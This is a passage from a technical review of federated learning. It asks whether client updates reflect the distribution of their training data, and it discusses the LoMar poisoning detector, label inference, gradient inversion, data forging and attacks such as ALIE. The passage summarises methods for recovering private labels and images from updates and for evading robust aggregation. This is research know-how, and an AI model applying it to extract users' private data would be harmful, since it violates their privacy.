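The first condition is the main problem for a detector that must work from the first round. Early in training, every client's update contains a large shared part, because almost any data will improve an untrained model. For example, if two clients have gradients (3, 1) and (3, −1), their cosine similarity is 0.8. Once training has removed the shared part, (0, 1) and (0, −1) remain, with a similarity of −1. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Bold but Cautious*, found that the angle between two clients' gradients grew over training at every level of non-IID data they tried. Differences in data are therefore hardest to detect at the start. If the server waits ten rounds before using the detector, attackers can influence the model during those rounds, unless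 the server then restarts training without them, as Auror does.

The result also covers fewer differences in data than it may seem. Sattler and colleagues call clients "congruent" if one model can fit all their data. In a test with two clients, one had the digits 0 to 4 and the other had 5 to 9. Over 1,000 rounds, both clients' updates shrank towards zero, whereas the updates of clients with swapped labels stayed large. This is encouraging for detecting label flipping, since the effect of honest label skew on updates might fade with training while that of a real conflict over labels persists. But honest clients can also have conflicting labels, and Sattler and colleagues give the example of users who disagree about which faces are attractive.

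### Label proportions from the final layer

The link between updates and data is easiest to derive for the final layer of a classifier. This layer computes a score for each class from an example's features and adds a constant called the bias of that class. With the usual cross-entropy loss, one example's gradient for the bias of class $i$ is $s_i - 1$ if the example has label $i$ and $s_i$ otherwise, where $s_i$ is the softmax probability the model gives class $i$. A training step on that example therefore raises the bias of the correct class and lowers all the others.

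Chen and Vikalo (2023), in *Heterogeneity-Guided Client Sampling*, use this to relate a client's update to its label proportions. Let $D_i$ be the share of the client's examples with label $i$, and let $\mathcal{E}_i$ be the average probability that the model wrongly gives to class $i$ on examples of other classes. The examples of class $i$ raise its bias in proportion to the probability they lose to other classes, which is about $\sum_{c\neq i}\mathcal{E}_c$. The remaining examples lower it in proportion to $\mathcal{E}_i$. For one step on all the client's data, the expected change is

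$$\Delta b_i \approx \eta\Big[D_i\sum_{c\neq i}\mathcal{E}_c - (1-D_i)\,\mathcal{E}_i\Big] = \eta\Big(D_i\sum_{c}\mathcal{E}_c - \mathcal{E}_i\Big)$$

When training makes several passes over the data, Chen and Vikalo multiply this by the number of passes, which is reasonable only while the model's mistakes stay roughly constant. The formula also assumes that the model is equally likely to mistake any other class for class $i$, but a classifier mistakes cats for dogs more often than it mistakes lorries for dogs.

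An untrained model with $C$ classes gives each class a probability of about $1/C$, so every $\mathcal{E}_i$ is about $1/C$ and the formula reduces to $\eta(D_i - 1/C)$. The table applies this to a client with three classes and a learning rate of 0.1. The last column is for a partly trained model with $\mathcal{E}$ values of 0.05, 0.10 and 0.15.

| Class | Share of data | Bias change, untrained model | Bias change, partly trained model |
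|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | +0.0267 | +0.013 |
| B | 30% | −0.0033 | −0.001 |
| C | 10% | −0.0233 | −0.012 |

To recover the shares from the untrained model, the server divides each change by 0.1 and adds 1/3, which gives exactly 60%, 30% and 10%. On the partly trained model, the same rule would give 46%, 32% and 21%. To get the right shares there, the server needs the current $\mathcal{E}$ values, which it can estimate by running the model on a few labelled examples of its own.

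If the client maliciously relabels all its Cs as As, the bias changes for the untrained model become +0.0367, −0.0033 and −0.0333. An honest client with 70% As, 30% Bs and no Cs would send the same values. The server can infer from the biases which labels the client used, but not whether they were correct.

The derivation assumes plain gradient descent. Chen and Vikalo point out that optimisers such as Adam, which rescale each step, produce updates that are not proportional to the gradient, and that extra terms in the loss can also break the relationship. They estimate how balanced each client's labels are, without attempting exact recovery, so that the server can choose balanced clients more often.

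The final layer's weights are a simpler signal of which classes a client has. Each class has its own row of weights, and *CADIS* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) proves that training on one example raises the row for its label and lowers every other row. The proof requires non-negative features, which common activation functions such as ReLU provide. If a client has no examples of a class, training can only lower that class's weights or leave them unchanged, so a rise in any of them shows that the client has the class.

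Nguyen and colleagues also state the converse, that at least one weight in the row rises whenever the class is present. This does not always hold. If the examples in the table all had similar features, the rows for B and C would fall along with their biases, even though the client has both classes. The converse may still be a good rule, because a row has many weights and only one needs to rise. In *Decaf*, Dai, Zhou and Fu (2024) used it to identify missing classes and reported no errors on five datasets, even when a class made up 1% of a client's data.

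Nguyen and colleagues use the final layer to group clients with similar data. They consider the change in a single round too small to use alone, so they accumulate similarity estimates over many rounds. Needing many rounds is another difficulty for a detector that must decide immediately.

### How well servers can infer label proportions

After finding the missing classes, Dai and colleagues estimate the share of each remaining class. The server trains the current model on a few examples of each class, records how the final layer changes, and finds the mixture of these changes that best matches the client's update. The method needs only a single round and does not interfere with training.

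The estimates are very accurate when the classes are balanced. For an MNIST client with 10% of each digit, they ranged from 9.3% to 11.4%. Class proportions are harder to estimate when a client's data is skewed. The table shows the results for a client with only three classes.

| Dataset | True shares | Inferred shares |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 41.7%, 8.3%, 50.0% | 40.9%, 11.4%, 47.7% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 41.7%, 8.3%, 50.0% | 39.0%, 24.9%, 36.1% |
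| CIFAR-10 | 40.0%, 10.0%, 50.0% | 36.8%, 25.3%, 37.9% |

On Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10, the method identified the right classes but estimated their shares to be much more equal than they were. Dai and colleagues say that the largest error is consistently below five percentage points when a client has every class, but their tables include larger errors. For one such client on CIFAR-10, they estimated 15.7% for a class with a true share of 24%.

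Chen and Vikalo (2024), in *Recovering Labels from Local Updates in Federated Learning*, got better results using a fuller version of the bias formula, with a separate confusion rate for every pair of classes. They tested it on untrained models with batches of 32 to 256 images. After one local epoch, the server recovered at least 99.6% of the labels. After ten, which their formula treats as ten batches, it recovered between 90% and 100%. Label skew did little to reduce accuracy. On CIFAR-10 with ten epochs, accuracy was 96% for the most skewed clients and 93% for the least skewed.

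Training the model reduced label recovery more. Recovery had fallen to about 80% by the time the shared model was 80% accurate, because a model that makes few mistakes produces small gradients, which noise affects more. Label proportions are therefore easiest to recover in the first round, whereas cosine similarity shows conflicts between clients more clearly later in training. A detector could in principle use both, though each would be weaker for part of training.

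These methods also depend on details that a server may not have. The 2024 method requires the batch size, the learning rate and the number of local epochs. Ma, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Whispers of Data*, object that the size of a final-layer change depends on the client's dataset size and amount of local training, and that privacy noise can hide the change. They instead simulate clients with many different label mixes, record how accuracy on each class changes over the rounds, and train a second model to infer the mix from this record. They report that this works on images and news text, even with privacy noise.

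Label inference also works on graph neural networks, which learn from data such as social networks. In *Fed-Listing* (2026), the server simulates whole federated training runs and uses them to train an attack model. In *EC-LDA* (2025), the server can also tamper with the model it sends to clients.

### Reconstructing the inputs

Servers can sometimes recover the training examples themselves. The simplest case is a network whose first layer is fully connected, so that every neuron receives the whole input. For a single example $x$, the gradient for a neuron's weights is $c\,x$ and the gradient for its bias is $c$, where $c$ is a number that depends on the rest of the network. Dividing the weight gradient by the bias gradient gives $x$ exactly. If the weight gradient is (−0.1, −0.4) and the bias gradient is −0.5, the input was (0.2, 0.8).

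With a batch, the examples' gradients add up. In *Gradient Inversion through Linear and Affine Subspace Constraints*, Bouros and Liavas (2026) explain that the weight gradients of a fully connected layer are then linear combinations of the layer's inputs. Dividing a neuron's weight gradient by its bias gradient still recovers the input if only one example activates that neuron. In *Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning*, Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi (2026) start with these neurons, work out each recovered example's label and subtract that example's contribution from the gradient. Some of the remaining neurons then depend on only one unknown example, so the process can continue.

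The table shows the share of images this method recovered exactly from one FedSGD step. The network was honestly initialised and had 1,000 neurons in its first layer.

| Dataset | Batch of 64 | Batch of 128 | Batch of 256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 48% | 2% | 0.2% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 100% | 72% | 5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 99% | 67% | 22% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 96% | 88% | 27% |
| ImageNet (photographs) | 100% | 95% | 18% |

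This is a large advance on earlier exact methods that only observe honest training. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi report that those methods reached batches of about 25 in 2024 and 65 in 2025. They also call recovery near-complete on image benchmarks at batch sizes up to 128, which is true of ImageNet but plainly not of MNIST. A server that tampers with the network's first layer can do much better, recovering over 90% of batches of several hundred on many datasets.

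The method has not been extended to FedAvg, where the server sees only the start and end of a client's training. For this setting, Ghosh and Bhattacharya (2026), in *A Path Integral Surrogate for Multi-Step Gradient Inversion in Federated Learning*, guess the path between those two points and adjust a set of dummy images until the average gradient along the path matches the client's update. Their tests used small convolutional networks and up to 250 local steps. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of small photographs, the typical pixel error was about 5% of the full brightness range after 100 steps and 7% after 250. An older attack that treats the update as a single gradient had errors of about 18% and 24%.

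Recovery was worse when a client had fewer classes, so heavily skewed clients may leak less of their inputs in this way. Even so, 250 steps is close to the 300 in McMahan and colleagues' FedAvg example, and taking many local steps is clearly not enough to hide the data.

*A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning* (2026) describes extensions to large batches, multiple rounds and language models. *GUIDE* (2025) notes, however, that attacks built on generative models usually assume the attacker has trained an image generator in advance on a second dataset similar to the victim's. Some of the detail in these attacks' reconstructions, which are among the most realistic, may therefore come from the generator and not from the update.

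### Why recovery does not establish the literal claim

This is very strong evidence that updates carry information about the distribution of the training data, but almost no evidence that they literally follow it. In the three-class example, the server used the learning rate and the state of the model to recover shares of 60%, 30% and 10% from changes of +0.0267, −0.0033 and −0.0233. Two of these changes are negative, and all three would halve if the client halved its learning rate, even with the same data.

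Sattler and colleagues' experiments are more direct evidence against the literal claim. The updates separated when labels were swapped, even though the distribution of the images stayed approximately the same in every group. Clients with different digits had very different images, but both sets of updates shrank towards zero. In these cases the updates reflected how the data conflicted with the current model, and the distribution of the inputs predicted the updates poorly.

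Even exactly reconstructed examples can be unrepresentative of a client's data. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi recovered 61 of the 256 images in one batch. Most were unusual images, which are more likely to activate a neuron that no other image does. The distribution of the recovered images therefore differed from that of the batch.

The difference matters for density-based defences because they perform none of these recovery steps. LoMar measures distances between the updates as they arrive, so information that a server could extract with a model of the training process may have little effect on LoMar's score. A defence could first estimate each client's label proportions and compare those, but the estimates would describe the labels the client used, including any flipped ones. To check whether the labels were right, the server would also need to recover the private inputs.

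## The view that updates are a poor guide to the data

A sceptic can object that updates depend on how a client trains as well as on its data, so a detector that only measures distances between updates cannot be used to determine which of the two made them differ. On this view, updates carry information about the data, but similar updates are weak evidence of similar datasets.

### Causes other than the data

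For example, a client might train a model with one parameter $w$ to match the two numbers it holds, 0 and 4. The loss on a number $a$ is $\tfrac{1}{2}(w-a)^2$ and the gradient is $w-a$, so each step moves $w$ towards the numbers used in that step. In the baseline, the client starts from $w = 0$ and takes one step on both numbers with a learning rate of 0.1.

| Change from the baseline | Update |
|---|---|
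| None | +0.20 |
| Start from $w = 5$ | −0.30 |
| Learning rate of 0.2 | +0.40 |
| Adam instead of plain gradient descent | +0.10 |
| Ten steps instead of one | +1.30 |
| One number per step, 0 then 4 | +0.40 |
| One number per step, 4 then 0 | +0.36 |
| Privacy noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 | usually between −0.2 and +0.6 |

An update depends on the starting model because a gradient measures the gap between the model and the data. The same data will push a parameter up if it starts too low and down if it starts too high. The update also depends on the learning rate, which scales a single step and, over many steps, changes the path that training takes.

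Adam divides each parameter's step by an estimate of how large that parameter's gradients usually are. On the first step, this leaves only the sign of the gradient, so every parameter moves by the learning rate. If two clients have gradients of (1, 0.01) and (0.01, 1), the cosine similarity between the gradients is only 0.02, but the clients' first Adam updates are identical.

Extra local steps bring $w$ closer to the client's own best value of 2. The order of the batches matters because later steps partly undo earlier ones. The effect is small in the table, but with a learning rate of 0.5 the two orders would give updates of 2 and 1. In *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) describe an earlier attack on neural networks that changed only the order of the data. The attack could slow or stop learning, or teach the model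 behaviour that was not in the dataset.

The noise that clients add for privacy can be much larger than the updates themselves. Suppose an update has a length of 1 and a million entries, and the client adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to each entry. The noise has a length of about 10, so two clients with identical data would send updates with a cosine similarity of about 0.01. Averaging the updates of 1,000 clients reduces the noise to a length of about 0.3, so training can still work even when individual updates are too noisy to compare.

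Only some of these causes affect a detector, because only some can make one client stand out within a round. The number of steps, the order of batches and the noise can all differ between clients, but the server sends every client the same model and usually sets the same learning rate and optimiser for all of them.

Clients can take very different numbers of local steps. *Conflict, Feasibility, Faithfulness, Displacement* (2026) gives figures for simulated clients whose labels become more skewed as a parameter α decreases. At α = 10, the largest client had 1.5 times as much data as the smallest, and clients took between 47 and 78 steps. At α = 0.1, the largest had 39.6 times as much, and clients took between 1 and 240 steps. In the one-parameter example, one step gives an update of 0.20 and 240 steps give 2.00. A more skewed label split can therefore spread out the updates through differences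 in step counts as well as in labels. Giving every client the same number of steps would remove the step-count effect.

Clients may also train models of different sizes. In some systems, a device with little memory trains a narrower slice of the shared network, and a slice half as wide has only about a quarter of the parameters. Moayedikia and Troncoso Lora (2026), in *Capacity Confounds and Coverage Guarantees in Adaptive Sub-model Federated Learning*, tested whether a server in such a system can tell which clients have unusual data. They compared each client's true label skew with the distance between its update and the global update. In every experiment on images, narrower models had more divergent updates. Among clients whose models had the same width, divergence carried little or no information about label skew.

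This is unusually direct evidence for the sceptical view, because the researchers knew the true skew of the data. It may not apply to systems where every client trains the full model, because even clients of equal width were compared with a global update that clients of other widths had helped form.

### How similar honest updates are

Li, Ngai and Voigt (2023), in *An Experimental Study of Byzantine-Robust Aggregation Schemes in Federated Learning*, measured the cosine similarity between every pair of client updates when no client was attacking. Their 20 clients trained a two-layer perceptron on MNIST and a small convolutional transformer on CIFAR-10. They split each dataset in two ways, one IID and one so skewed that every client had no examples of some classes.

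Under FedSGD, the similarities between pairs of updates varied widely on both IID and non-IID splits, and many were below zero. Under FedAvg, the updates pointed in almost the same direction when the data were IID, but were less similar when the data were non-IID.

Under FedSGD, clients with equivalent data often sent updates that pointed away from each other. This may be weaker evidence against a link between updates and data than it looks, because each client in this study sent the gradient of one random batch (128 images for MNIST, 64 for CIFAR-10), whereas the original algorithm uses the client's whole dataset. A CIFAR-10 client had 2,500 images, so each update reflected under 3% of its data.

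A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. Let $g$ be the average gradient over the common pool of data, let $\sigma^2$ be the variance of single-example gradients, summed over all parameters, and let $B$ be the batch size. The cosine similarity between two clients is then roughly

$$\frac{\|g\|^2}{\|g\|^2 + \sigma^2/B}$$

If $\sigma^2$ is 640 times $\|g\|^2$, a batch of 64 gives a similarity of 0.09, and a batch of 2,500 gives 0.80. In FedAvg, each client took 50 steps before sending its update. On CIFAR-10 that is 3,200 images, more than the client's whole dataset, so most of the noise from individual batches would average out. The low similarities under FedSGD are therefore probably due to the small batches. They are good evidence that a single-batch update summarizes a client's data poorly, but not that a full gradient would.

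In an earlier study, *On Large-Cohort Training for Federated Learning*, Charles, Garrett and colleagues (2021), mostly at Google, found the opposite ordering. They trained a model to predict the next word in posts on the forum Stack Overflow, where each of the 342,477 clients was a different author. Each FedSGD client computed one gradient on all its data, while each FedAvg client made one pass over its data in smaller batches. With 50 clients per round, the FedAvg updates were on average almost at right angles to each other, and the FedSGD updates were more similar.

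The length of the average update supports this. If 50 updates of length 1 are all at right angles, their average has a length of 0.14, and the length is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of clients. Charles and colleagues found that FedAvg followed this rule closely after the first few rounds, whereas the length under FedSGD fell only slightly as they added clients.

The two studies are compatible. Extra local steps reduce the noise from batches but also let each client move further towards its own best model. The first effect probably dominates when clients have IID data and small batches, and the second when each client is a different person. The interpretation of a given similarity therefore depends on the clients and how they train. A value near zero could be normal among Stack Overflow authors but very suspicious among IID clients using FedAvg.

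### Whether similar parameters mean similar data

*Federated Learning with Uncertainty-Based Client Clustering for Fleet-Wide Fault Diagnosis* (Lu, Fink and colleagues, 2023) compared clients' parameters with their data more directly. The clients diagnosed faults in bearings from their vibrations. The detailed analysis used data from Paderborn University, with three clients under each of four operating conditions. Under each condition, one client had examples of healthy bearings, inner-ring faults and outer-ring faults, one had no outer-ring faults, and one had no inner-ring faults.

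Lu and colleagues judged from the vibration amplitudes that two of the conditions were alike and the other two differed from those and from each other, so the right grouping was one cluster of six clients and two clusters of three. They tried two methods of finding this grouping. The first measured the cosine similarity between the clients' parameters. In the second, each client ran the other clients' models on its own data and reported how uncertain their predictions were.

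After the first round, every pair of clients had a cosine similarity above 0.8. The cosine method had not found the intended groups after 50 rounds, while the uncertainty method found them by the third. Average accuracy on test data that included every fault was 80.1% with the cosine method, 98.1% with a single FedAvg model and 99.9% with the uncertainty method. Lu and colleagues conclude that similar parameters early in training do not necessarily mean similar data.

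The conclusion applies less clearly to updates, because the cosine method compared whole sets of parameters. Suppose the starting model's parameter vector has length 10, and two clients each add a change of length 1, at right angles to the starting vector and to each other. Their parameters then have a cosine similarity of 0.99, but their updates have a similarity of 0. The server can always compute the updates by subtracting the starting model, which it sent to the clients.

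The cosine method's final clusters also suggest that the parameters reflected which faults each client had seen, which is label skew, more than its operating condition. One cluster contained exactly the four clients with no inner-ring faults, another contained three of the four with no outer-ring faults, and a third contained two of the four with both kinds. Only the fourth cluster was mixed. This would also explain the low accuracy, because clients that lack the same fault cannot learn it from each other. The parameters were probably a reasonable guide to label skew, but not to the operating conditions that the researchers wanted to identify.

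Other work has found a closer match. In a test in *Dynamic Clustering for Personalized Federated Learning on Heterogeneous Edge Devices* (2025), the distances between clients' trained parameters had a similar pattern to the differences between their data distributions, and two clients with identical distributions had the closest parameters. *Opinion Dynamics-based Coalition Formation for Federated Learning in Heterogeneous IoT Systems* (2026) also treats parameters as a proxy for the data, but warns that Euclidean distance and cosine similarity can disagree. For example, updates of (1, 0) and (10, 0) point in the same direction but are 9 apart, and a difference in step counts alone could cause this.

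### Whether different datasets can give the same update

In the one-parameter example, a client with the numbers 0 and 4 would send the same full-batch update as a client with two 2s, because only the average affects the update. Researchers who study data forging ask whether something similar can happen in real networks. They usually consider a dispute over training records, in which a model's owner claims to have trained on data other than what was actually used.

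Thudi and colleagues argued that forging is practical. An owner who has to delete someone's data could leave the model unchanged and look for other examples that would have produced the same training steps. Their method draws many random batches from the remaining data and keeps the one whose update is closest to the original. They also proved that, for two datasets drawn from the same distribution, the chance of finding a match within any fixed error approaches certainty as the batches grow. This proof gives the sceptical view little support, because large samples from one distribution have nearly the same average gradient, as one would expect if updates reflect the distribution.

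The main reply is *Unforgeability in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2023), which gives conditions under which no other set of examples can reproduce a training step exactly. These conditions held at every point in training that the researchers sampled, including some that the earlier method had classed as forgeable. The disagreement is largely about how much error to allow. The 2023 paper allows none, on the grounds that small errors grow into visible differences between the final models.

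Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, consider zero error unrealistic because different hardware rounds numbers differently. They measured this rounding error by repeating training steps on four models for tables, images and text. At standard precision, the absolute error was about one millionth or less. When existing forging methods had to replace a whole batch, the resulting update differed from the original by at least 10,000 times the largest rounding error, so an auditor could easily detect the forgery.

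One side result does support the sceptical view. On MNIST, the model's loss on an image predicted how well another image could replace it, but the distance between the two images did not. Once the model classified an image confidently, that image's gradient was tiny, and another image with a tiny gradient could replace it. If updates followed the distribution of the inputs, similar images should have been better substitutes.

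Suliman and colleagues also examined exact matches in fully connected networks. Two different single examples can never give the same gradient, but two different batches can. Suppose a batch has $b$ images of $d$ pixels and the first hidden layer has $d_1$ neurons. A change to the pixels leaves the gradient untouched if it meets two conditions:

- Every neuron in the first layer receives the same total input for each image as before, which gives $d_1 b$ equations.
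- The changes cancel out in the gradient of the first layer's weights, which gives another $d_1 d$ equations.

This construction adjusts $db$ pixel values to satisfy $d_1(d+b)$ equations, so infinitely many alternatives exist whenever $db > d_1(d+b)$. For example, a FedSGD client with 600 MNIST images and 200 neurons in the first layer has 470,400 pixel values and 276,800 equations. The labels stay the same in this construction. For a single-layer network, such as the logistic regression in LoMar's MNIST experiments, alternatives with different labels also exist, and any batch of more than ten images is large enough.

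This is consistent with the exact recovery of images described earlier, because that experiment used 1,000 neurons in the first layer, and having more neurons than pixels always gives more equations than unknowns. Most of the alternatives are not valid data, since real pixels are whole numbers from 0 to 255 and each real label is a single class. Suliman and colleagues suspect that finding a valid alternative is computationally infeasible.

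Dixit, Hui and Saab (2025), in *The Measure of Deception*, reach a similar conclusion for single examples. They prove that the set of inputs whose gradient is within $\epsilon$ of a target shrinks quickly as $\epsilon$ falls, so a random input is very unlikely to match. But the inputs that match can be far apart. In one of their examples, the gradient depends only on the input's length, so two inputs that point in different directions can have the same gradient.

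The evidence favours the view that forging is hard when an auditor is checking, but it is less reassuring for a server looking for poisoned updates. An auditor can reject a mismatch slightly above rounding error, whereas the server has to accept the much larger differences between honest clients. A client with quite different data could stay within that margin without matching anyone exactly. Dixit and colleagues suggest that auditors could spot forged data because it would look unnatural, but a federated server never sees the data.

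### Updates that come from no data

The objection from model poisoning is simpler. A malicious client can invent its update, which need not look unusual, so an ordinary-looking update does not prove that the client trained on ordinary data.

Defenders can reply that a detector only needs honest clients' updates to resemble one another, as in the charitable reading of Auror's premise. If honest updates form a compact group, the server can reject anything outside it, and an attacker who stays inside can do little damage. However, random batches can prevent honest updates from forming such a group, even when the honest clients have IID data.

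Li, Ngai and Voigt ran attack experiments that can test this. Five of the 20 clients were malicious. In an attack called A Little Is Enough (ALIE), the attackers calculate, for each parameter, the mean and standard deviation of the honest updates and send values slightly away from the mean. The table gives the model's accuracy on CIFAR-10 with IID data. Random guessing would score 10%, and plain averaging with no attack scored 82.4% under FedSGD and 80.2% under FedAvg.

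| Method | FedSGD under ALIE | FedAvg under ALIE |
|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 10.0% | 78.1% |
| Krum | 10.0% | 75.6% |
| Median | 10.0% | 76.5% |
| Average of the larger cosine cluster | 77.5% | 78.1% |
| The same, after shortening long updates | 10.0% | 77.7% |

The ALIE attack did little harm under FedAvg, where honest updates were nearly aligned, and it defeated most methods under FedSGD, where they were scattered. This fits the reply, but plain averaging did as well as any defence under FedAvg. ALIE scales its changes to the spread of the honest updates, so it probably did little harm under FedAvg because that spread was small, not because the defences detected the attackers.

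FedSGD and FedAvg differ in other ways too, so a second experiment is useful. Li, Ngai and Voigt kept FedSGD and raised the batch size from 64 to 2,500, the client's whole dataset. Plain averaging and several defences became more robust, so regularity among honest clients helps. But even at 2,500, only the cosine clustering with shortened updates reached an acceptable accuracy.

Scattered honest updates also create a problem for detectors based on distance. Suppose 50 honest updates have a length of 1 and are all at right angles to one another, much like the Stack Overflow updates. Any two of them are 1.41 apart. If an attacker takes the honest average, halves it and reverses its sign, the resulting update is only 1.01 from every honest one. It is closer to the honest updates than they are to one another, so a rule that ranks updates by how close their neighbours are would rank it above them.

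Li, Ngai and Voigt also tested this attack. On CIFAR-10 with IID data and FedSGD, it reduced Krum's accuracy from 67.5% to 58.2% and the median's from 78.8% to 44.4%. Plain averaging lost only about one percentage point, because five such attackers among 20 clients shorten the average update without reversing it. Krum's accuracy also fell from 72.0% to 54.5% under FedAvg, where the honest updates were nearly aligned, so scattered updates probably don't fully explain these losses.

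## What a gradient inherits from the inputs

The claim that model updates literally follow the distribution of the training data is most likely to hold in softmax regression, the single-layer logistic regression model that Li and colleagues used for three of LoMar's four datasets. The weights multiply the inputs directly, so the MNIST weights for one digit could be displayed as an image.

### The first step from zero weights

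The model gives class $r$ the score $w_r^T x + b_r$ on an input $x$, and softmax turns this into a probability $p_r$. As in the earlier formula for the final layer, the gradient for the bias of class $r$ is $p_r - 1[y=r]$, where $1[y=r]$ is 1 if the example's label $y$ is $r$ and 0 otherwise. The weights multiply $x$ in the score, so their gradient is the same quantity times $x$:

$$\nabla_{w_r} = (p_r - 1[y=r])\,x$$

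LoMar's experiments start with every weight at zero, where each of the $R$ classes has a probability of $1/R$. If a client takes one step on all its data, the update for class $r$ is

$$u^r = \eta\left(\pi_r m_r - \frac{m}{R}\right)$$

Here $\pi_r$ is the share of the client's examples in class $r$, $m_r$ is their average input and $m$ is the average of all the client's inputs. For a client with equal numbers of all ten digits, the row for 7 is the average image of a 7 minus the average of all the client's images, multiplied by $\eta/10$.

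The first update thus depends only on class shares and class averages. Two clients can agree on these and still have quite different inputs:

| Client | Inputs in class 1 | Inputs in class 2 | Update for class 1 | Update for class 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 3 | 0, 0 | +0.5η | −0.5η |
| B | 2, 2 | 0, 0 | +0.5η | −0.5η |

Both clients have half their examples in class 1, with an average input of 2 in that class and 1 overall. The update for class 1 is therefore $\eta(\tfrac12 \cdot 2 - \tfrac12 \cdot 1)$ for both, and no detector could distinguish the clients using this step alone.

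More steps separate A and B. With a learning rate of 0.1, the class 1 weight after two steps is 0.0938 for A and 0.0950 for B. While the weights are small, the second step depends mainly on the averages and on the average squared input, which is 2.5 for A and 2 for B. After 150 full-batch steps, A's weight is the larger, at about 1.09 compared with 1.01 for B. LoMar's MNIST clients take about 150 steps per round, since each has 600 images, uses a batch size of 20 and appears to make five passes over the data.

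Longer local training therefore makes the update reflect more of the data's distribution. This supports the claim that updates carry information about the data, but it does little to support the claim that they follow the same distribution. For example, a gap of 0.08 in one weight is evidence that two datasets differ, but it does not resemble either dataset.

### Averaging removes the shape of the inputs

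Model updates nearly follow the distribution of the training data when each client has one example and takes one step. With ten classes and all weights at zero, the weight row for the example's label changes by $0.9\eta x$ and every other row changes by $-0.1\eta x$. Across many such clients, the updates to each row follow a mixture of two rescaled copies of the input distribution.

With more examples, the client sends the average of these contributions. By the central limit theorem, the average of many independent draws with finite variance is approximately Gaussian (bell-shaped), whatever distribution the draws come from. Its standard deviation shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of draws.

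Suppose the ten digits are equally common, and a pixel is on (1) in 30% of the images of each digit and off (0) in the rest. One image contributes $0.9\eta$ to this pixel's weight for the digit 7 with probability 3%, $-0.1\eta$ with probability 27%, and otherwise nothing. The table shows how the first full-batch update varies between honest IID clients. Skewness measures how lopsided a distribution is, and is zero for a bell curve.

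| Images per client | Standard deviation | Skewness |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.164η | 4.9 |
| 20 | 0.037η | 1.1 |
| 600 | 0.0067η | 0.2 |

LoMar's MNIST setup uses 600 images, enough for the three possible values to combine into a distribution close to a bell curve. A pixel with many shades of grey would give nearly the same shape.

*Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2018) uses this effect to prove that a server can train safely by taking the median of each gradient entry across machines. The proof relies on a standard bound on how far the distribution of an average can be from Gaussian. The error in any cumulative probability is at most $0.4748\,S/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of values averaged and $S$ is their average cubed distance from the mean divided by the cubed standard deviation. For the pixel above, $S$ is about 5 and the bound at 600 images is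 0.10.

An example from Yin and colleagues shows that the shape of the input distribution can disappear even before the averaging. Each input to a linear regression is +1 or −1, chosen by a fair coin toss. An entry of the gradient on a single example is a constant plus a sum of terms with random signs, one for each of the other inputs and one for the noise in the target. With many inputs of similar importance, the distribution of this sum is already close to a bell curve. Yin and colleagues prove only that $S$ is at most 480, which would make the bound useless at 600 examples, but a direct calculation gives at most 1.73.

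Averaging works less well for rare features. LoMar's Amazon dataset has 10,000 features, and each client has 150 reviews. If a feature is non-zero in 1% of reviews, about 22% of clients have no review with it. The gradient for a feature is a multiple of the feature's value, so those clients send exactly zero for it, however many plain gradient steps they take. Updates probably keep more of the inputs' shape for sparse text than for other data. McMahan and colleagues give the example of a gradient that reveals which words a user typed.

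Averaging can help a detector even though it removes the distribution's shape. If a client with 60 images of each digit relabels all its 7s as 1s, the pixel's weight for the digit 1 rises by an extra $0.03\eta$ on the first step. That shift is 4.5 standard deviations when each client has 600 images, but less than a fifth of one standard deviation when each has a single image. Averaging shrinks the random differences between honest IID clients but leaves the effect of the relabelling in place. It therefore makes the separability claim more plausible and the literal claim less plausible. If the client relabels only six of its 7s, the shift is $0.003\eta$, less than half a standard deviation, and a detector would have to combine evidence from many pixels.

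When client data are non-IID, each client's update is centred on that client's class shares and averages. The updates then follow the distribution of those averages across clients, plus some noise. The differences between the centres do not shrink as clients collect more data.

### The rows for different classes depend on each other

LoMar multiplies one density ratio per class, on the assumption that the rows for different classes are independent. In softmax regression they cannot be. The probabilities $p_r$ add up to 1 and exactly one indicator $1[y=r]$ equals 1, so on any example

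$$\sum_{r=1}^{R} (p_r - 1[y=r])\,x = 0$$

The rows of the update add up to zero after any number of plain gradient steps, so they can't be independent unless every client sends the same update. If the rows were independent, the variance of their sum would be the sum of their variances. Their sum is always zero, so each row's variance would have to be zero too. Li and colleagues assume independence only given the label, but the same argument applies because the rows add up to zero whatever the labels are.

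With two classes, one row is the negative of the other, so both have the same distances between clients and the same density ratio. LoMar's product is therefore that ratio squared. A client that scores 1.24 on one row gets 1.54 overall, although the second row adds no evidence against it.

The dependence is weaker on average when there are more classes. If all ten rows vary equally, the average correlation between two of them is −0.11, so treating them as independent might be a tolerable approximation. But label flipping creates a much stronger link between the rows for the two labels involved. Relabelling 7s as 1s raises the row for 1 on the first step by exactly as much as it lowers the row for 7, and leaves the other eight unchanged. The product counts this shift twice. That may help LoMar catch the attacker, but it also penalises an honest client twice for having more 1s and fewer 7s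 than usual.

### The update in place of the weights

LoMar's Appendix B writes a client's predictions as $\mathrm{softmax}(u_i^T x + b)$, with the update where the classifier's weights should be. The client's model after training actually predicts

$$\mathrm{softmax}\big((w_t + u_i)^T x + b\big)$$

where $w_t$ is the shared model at the start of the round. The two expressions agree only if $w_t$ makes no difference to the predictions, as when it is zero. LoMar's experiments do start from zero, so the appendix is right about the first of their 200 rounds. It is generally wrong afterwards. Suppose the shared model has a weight of 2 for some feature and a client's update is −0.1. The client's model treats the feature as strong evidence for the class, with a weight of 1.9, while the appendix's formula treats it as weak evidence against.

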